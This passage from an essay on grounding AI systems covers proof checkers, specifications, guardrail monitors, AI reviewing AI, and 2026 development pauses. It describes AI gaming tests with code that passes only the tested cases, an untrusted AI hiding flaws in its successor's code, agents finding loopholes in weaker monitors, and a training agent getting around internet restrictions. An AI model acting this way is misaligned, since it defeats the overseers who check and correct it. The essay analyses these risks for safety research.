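Fast AI progress leaves less time for grounding, but it also produces systems that could do some of the work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Cyc's staff spent decades writing rules by hand. Current AI systems could draft such rules, label examples, translate regulations into formal statements and search for proofs.

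How much time AI systems save depends on what people still have to do themselves. Suppose a hospital wants a formal model of how it orders and stores medicines, which would take 80 weeks to write and then 20 weeks for pharmacists to review. If AI systems did all the writing instantly, the project would take 20 weeks instead of 100. Further improvements in the systems' abilities would not shorten it unless they also sped up the review.

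Review is fastest when a small program can do it. If developers judge code by running tests, an AI system can cheat by writing code that works only in the tested cases. Dalrymple points out that cheating is much harder with a proof, which has to cover every case. Developers don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof, because the checking program rejects any invalid step.

Ammann hopes to extend this method to neural networks that control physical systems, using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose a controller moves the temperature T of a room halfway towards 20°C every minute. Let V = (T − 20)². Each minute, the difference from 20°C halves, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value. V must therefore approach zero, and the temperature must approach 20°C. For a power grid, finding a suitable V by hand may be hopeless, but developers could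 train a second neural network to propose one. The checker would then only have to confirm that V falls from every state the grid might be in. As with the water tank, the result would hold only if the model of the grid was right.

Proof checkers also can't check whether a specification matches what people meant. For example, a firewall that accepts nothing meets the specification "every packet that the firewall accepts comes from a listed address", but it would cut the power grid off from its own engineers. Adding "the firewall accepts every packet from a listed address" fixes this, but an attacker who takes over a listed computer can still get in. Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

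AI systems can help with this too, even if nobody trusts them, though they are much more useful for finding flaws than for certifying that there are none. If a system objects that a firewall could meet the specification by blocking all traffic, an engineer can see at once that the objection is correct, whether or not the system is honest. But a system's report that it found no problems is informative only if the system is both competent and honest.

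Grounding work that depends on meaning has no equivalent of a proof checker, because no small program can confirm that a label such as "honest" is right. For contextualization, Bengio proposes that engineers decide which sources count as verified, instead of having people check individual statements. If the data came from 10,000 sources and each decision took ten minutes, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person-year. That is feasible, but a single bad decision could mark every error in a large database as verified.

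AI systems could speed up the rest of the review by checking each other's work, but they may miss errors they have in common. Suppose a system writes 1,000 specifications and misunderstands what the client wanted in 20 of them. A reviewer that catches 90% of such errors leaves 2. A copy of the same system may share most of the misunderstandings, catch only 20% of the errors and leave 16. Using a system with a different design and different training data should help, though most developers train their models on much the same text.

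Bengio is more worried that a system might introduce errors on purpose. He calls using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI a "crazy, dangerous bet", because such a system could hide flaws in code too complicated for people to read. The same concern applies to a system that writes the specifications for its own successor. Ammann's programme assumes that AI agents can be very helpful without anyone trusting them blindly, but she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, the agents' work would become less trustworthy as more of it became available.

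### Whether developers would use a finished system

Byrnes thinks even a superb reference world-model is about as likely as not to make little difference to developers. Other grounded systems might also make little difference, partly because of the computation they need. A guardrail as capable as the system it monitors would roughly double the computation required. Bengio thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm, but he worries that a clever agent could find loopholes in a monitor much less capable than itself.

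False alarms could be a bigger problem than computation. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 200 actions to complete a task has an 87% chance of at least one interruption. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a guardrail that wrongly blocks only about one harmless action in 4,000. Developers might be tempted to make the guardrail less sensitive, as with Byrnes's alarm for unclear concepts.

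Developers may also have to give up some performance, as Guide Labs reports for language models with named concepts. Bengio expects the Scientist AI to perform better instead, because a model that learns causes should cope better with new situations. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, was sceptical because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it really produced more capable systems. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies are too busy competing to consider a different method, even though they could afford it. LawZero has since published its paper, so the lack of published mathematics would be a weaker explanation if companies remain uninterested.

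Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to gamble on a new method than one that is winning. Bengio found this plausible but would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the work. He also expects early demand in fields such as banking, where customers need reliability more than maximum capability. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which could give businesses a financial reason to want systems with better evidence of safety.

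Nothing yet requires the leading developers to ground their systems in this way. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Bengio argues that governments would find it easier to require safe AI if someone had already shown that it could compete. But companies may not pay for that demonstration until governments require safe AI, which is a good argument for public funding like that from Canada and Germany.

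### Pauses and slower development

Several developers slowed down in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even if every developer had stopped all progress for two weeks, a horizon that doubles every four months would have been only about 8% shorter as a result.

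OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which is a much less demanding condition than having a grounded world model. A pause like this also stops the company's best models from helping with grounding, since they need tools to write programs and run proof checkers.

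A lasting slowdown would make a much bigger difference. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the horizon would grow 23-fold in three years instead of 512-fold. AI labour would also improve more slowly, but the pharmacists in the hospital example would still need only 20 weeks for their review. Slower development therefore helps most with work that people have to do themselves, such as choosing specifications and deciding which sources to trust.

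It is unclear whether AI development will slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither commitment limits how fast capabilities may grow. Later that month, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). For now, it would be unwise to assume a much slower pace when planning a grounding project.

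### What could be useful early

Since nobody knows how much time is left, Bengio wants a research plan that gives an "anytime answer", meaning one that is useful whenever time runs out and better if there is more time.

Verified software components fit this description best. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even on a crewed helicopter. Formal verification has always required a lot of skilled work, which ARIA hopes AI can greatly reduce. Its cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and after each cycle a separate team attacks what they have built. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team and a next proposal deadline of 31 October 2026. Each verified component would remain useful even if the rest of the programme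 failed.

LawZero's guardrail could also help before the full Scientist AI exists. Suppose a company's existing monitor misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions and the guardrail misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 2%, but if the guardrail misses everything the monitor misses, they still miss 10%. A guardrail made by retraining an existing language model may well share the blind spots of other language models, so LawZero should measure how much the errors overlap as well as how often its guardrail is right.

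Partial world models could be useful as alarms. Ammann wants monitors like the check for a stuck gauge on the water tank. Their models don't have to cover everything that might happen, as long as people don't take the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

Ammann also suggests formal models for fields such as epidemiology and climate science, where nobody can prove that a model is correct but a program can check whether its parts are consistent. If two health agencies wrote their epidemic models in the same formal language, a program could find the assumptions that differ, such as how many people each patient meets. The agencies could then collect data on that question while still arguing about the forecast.
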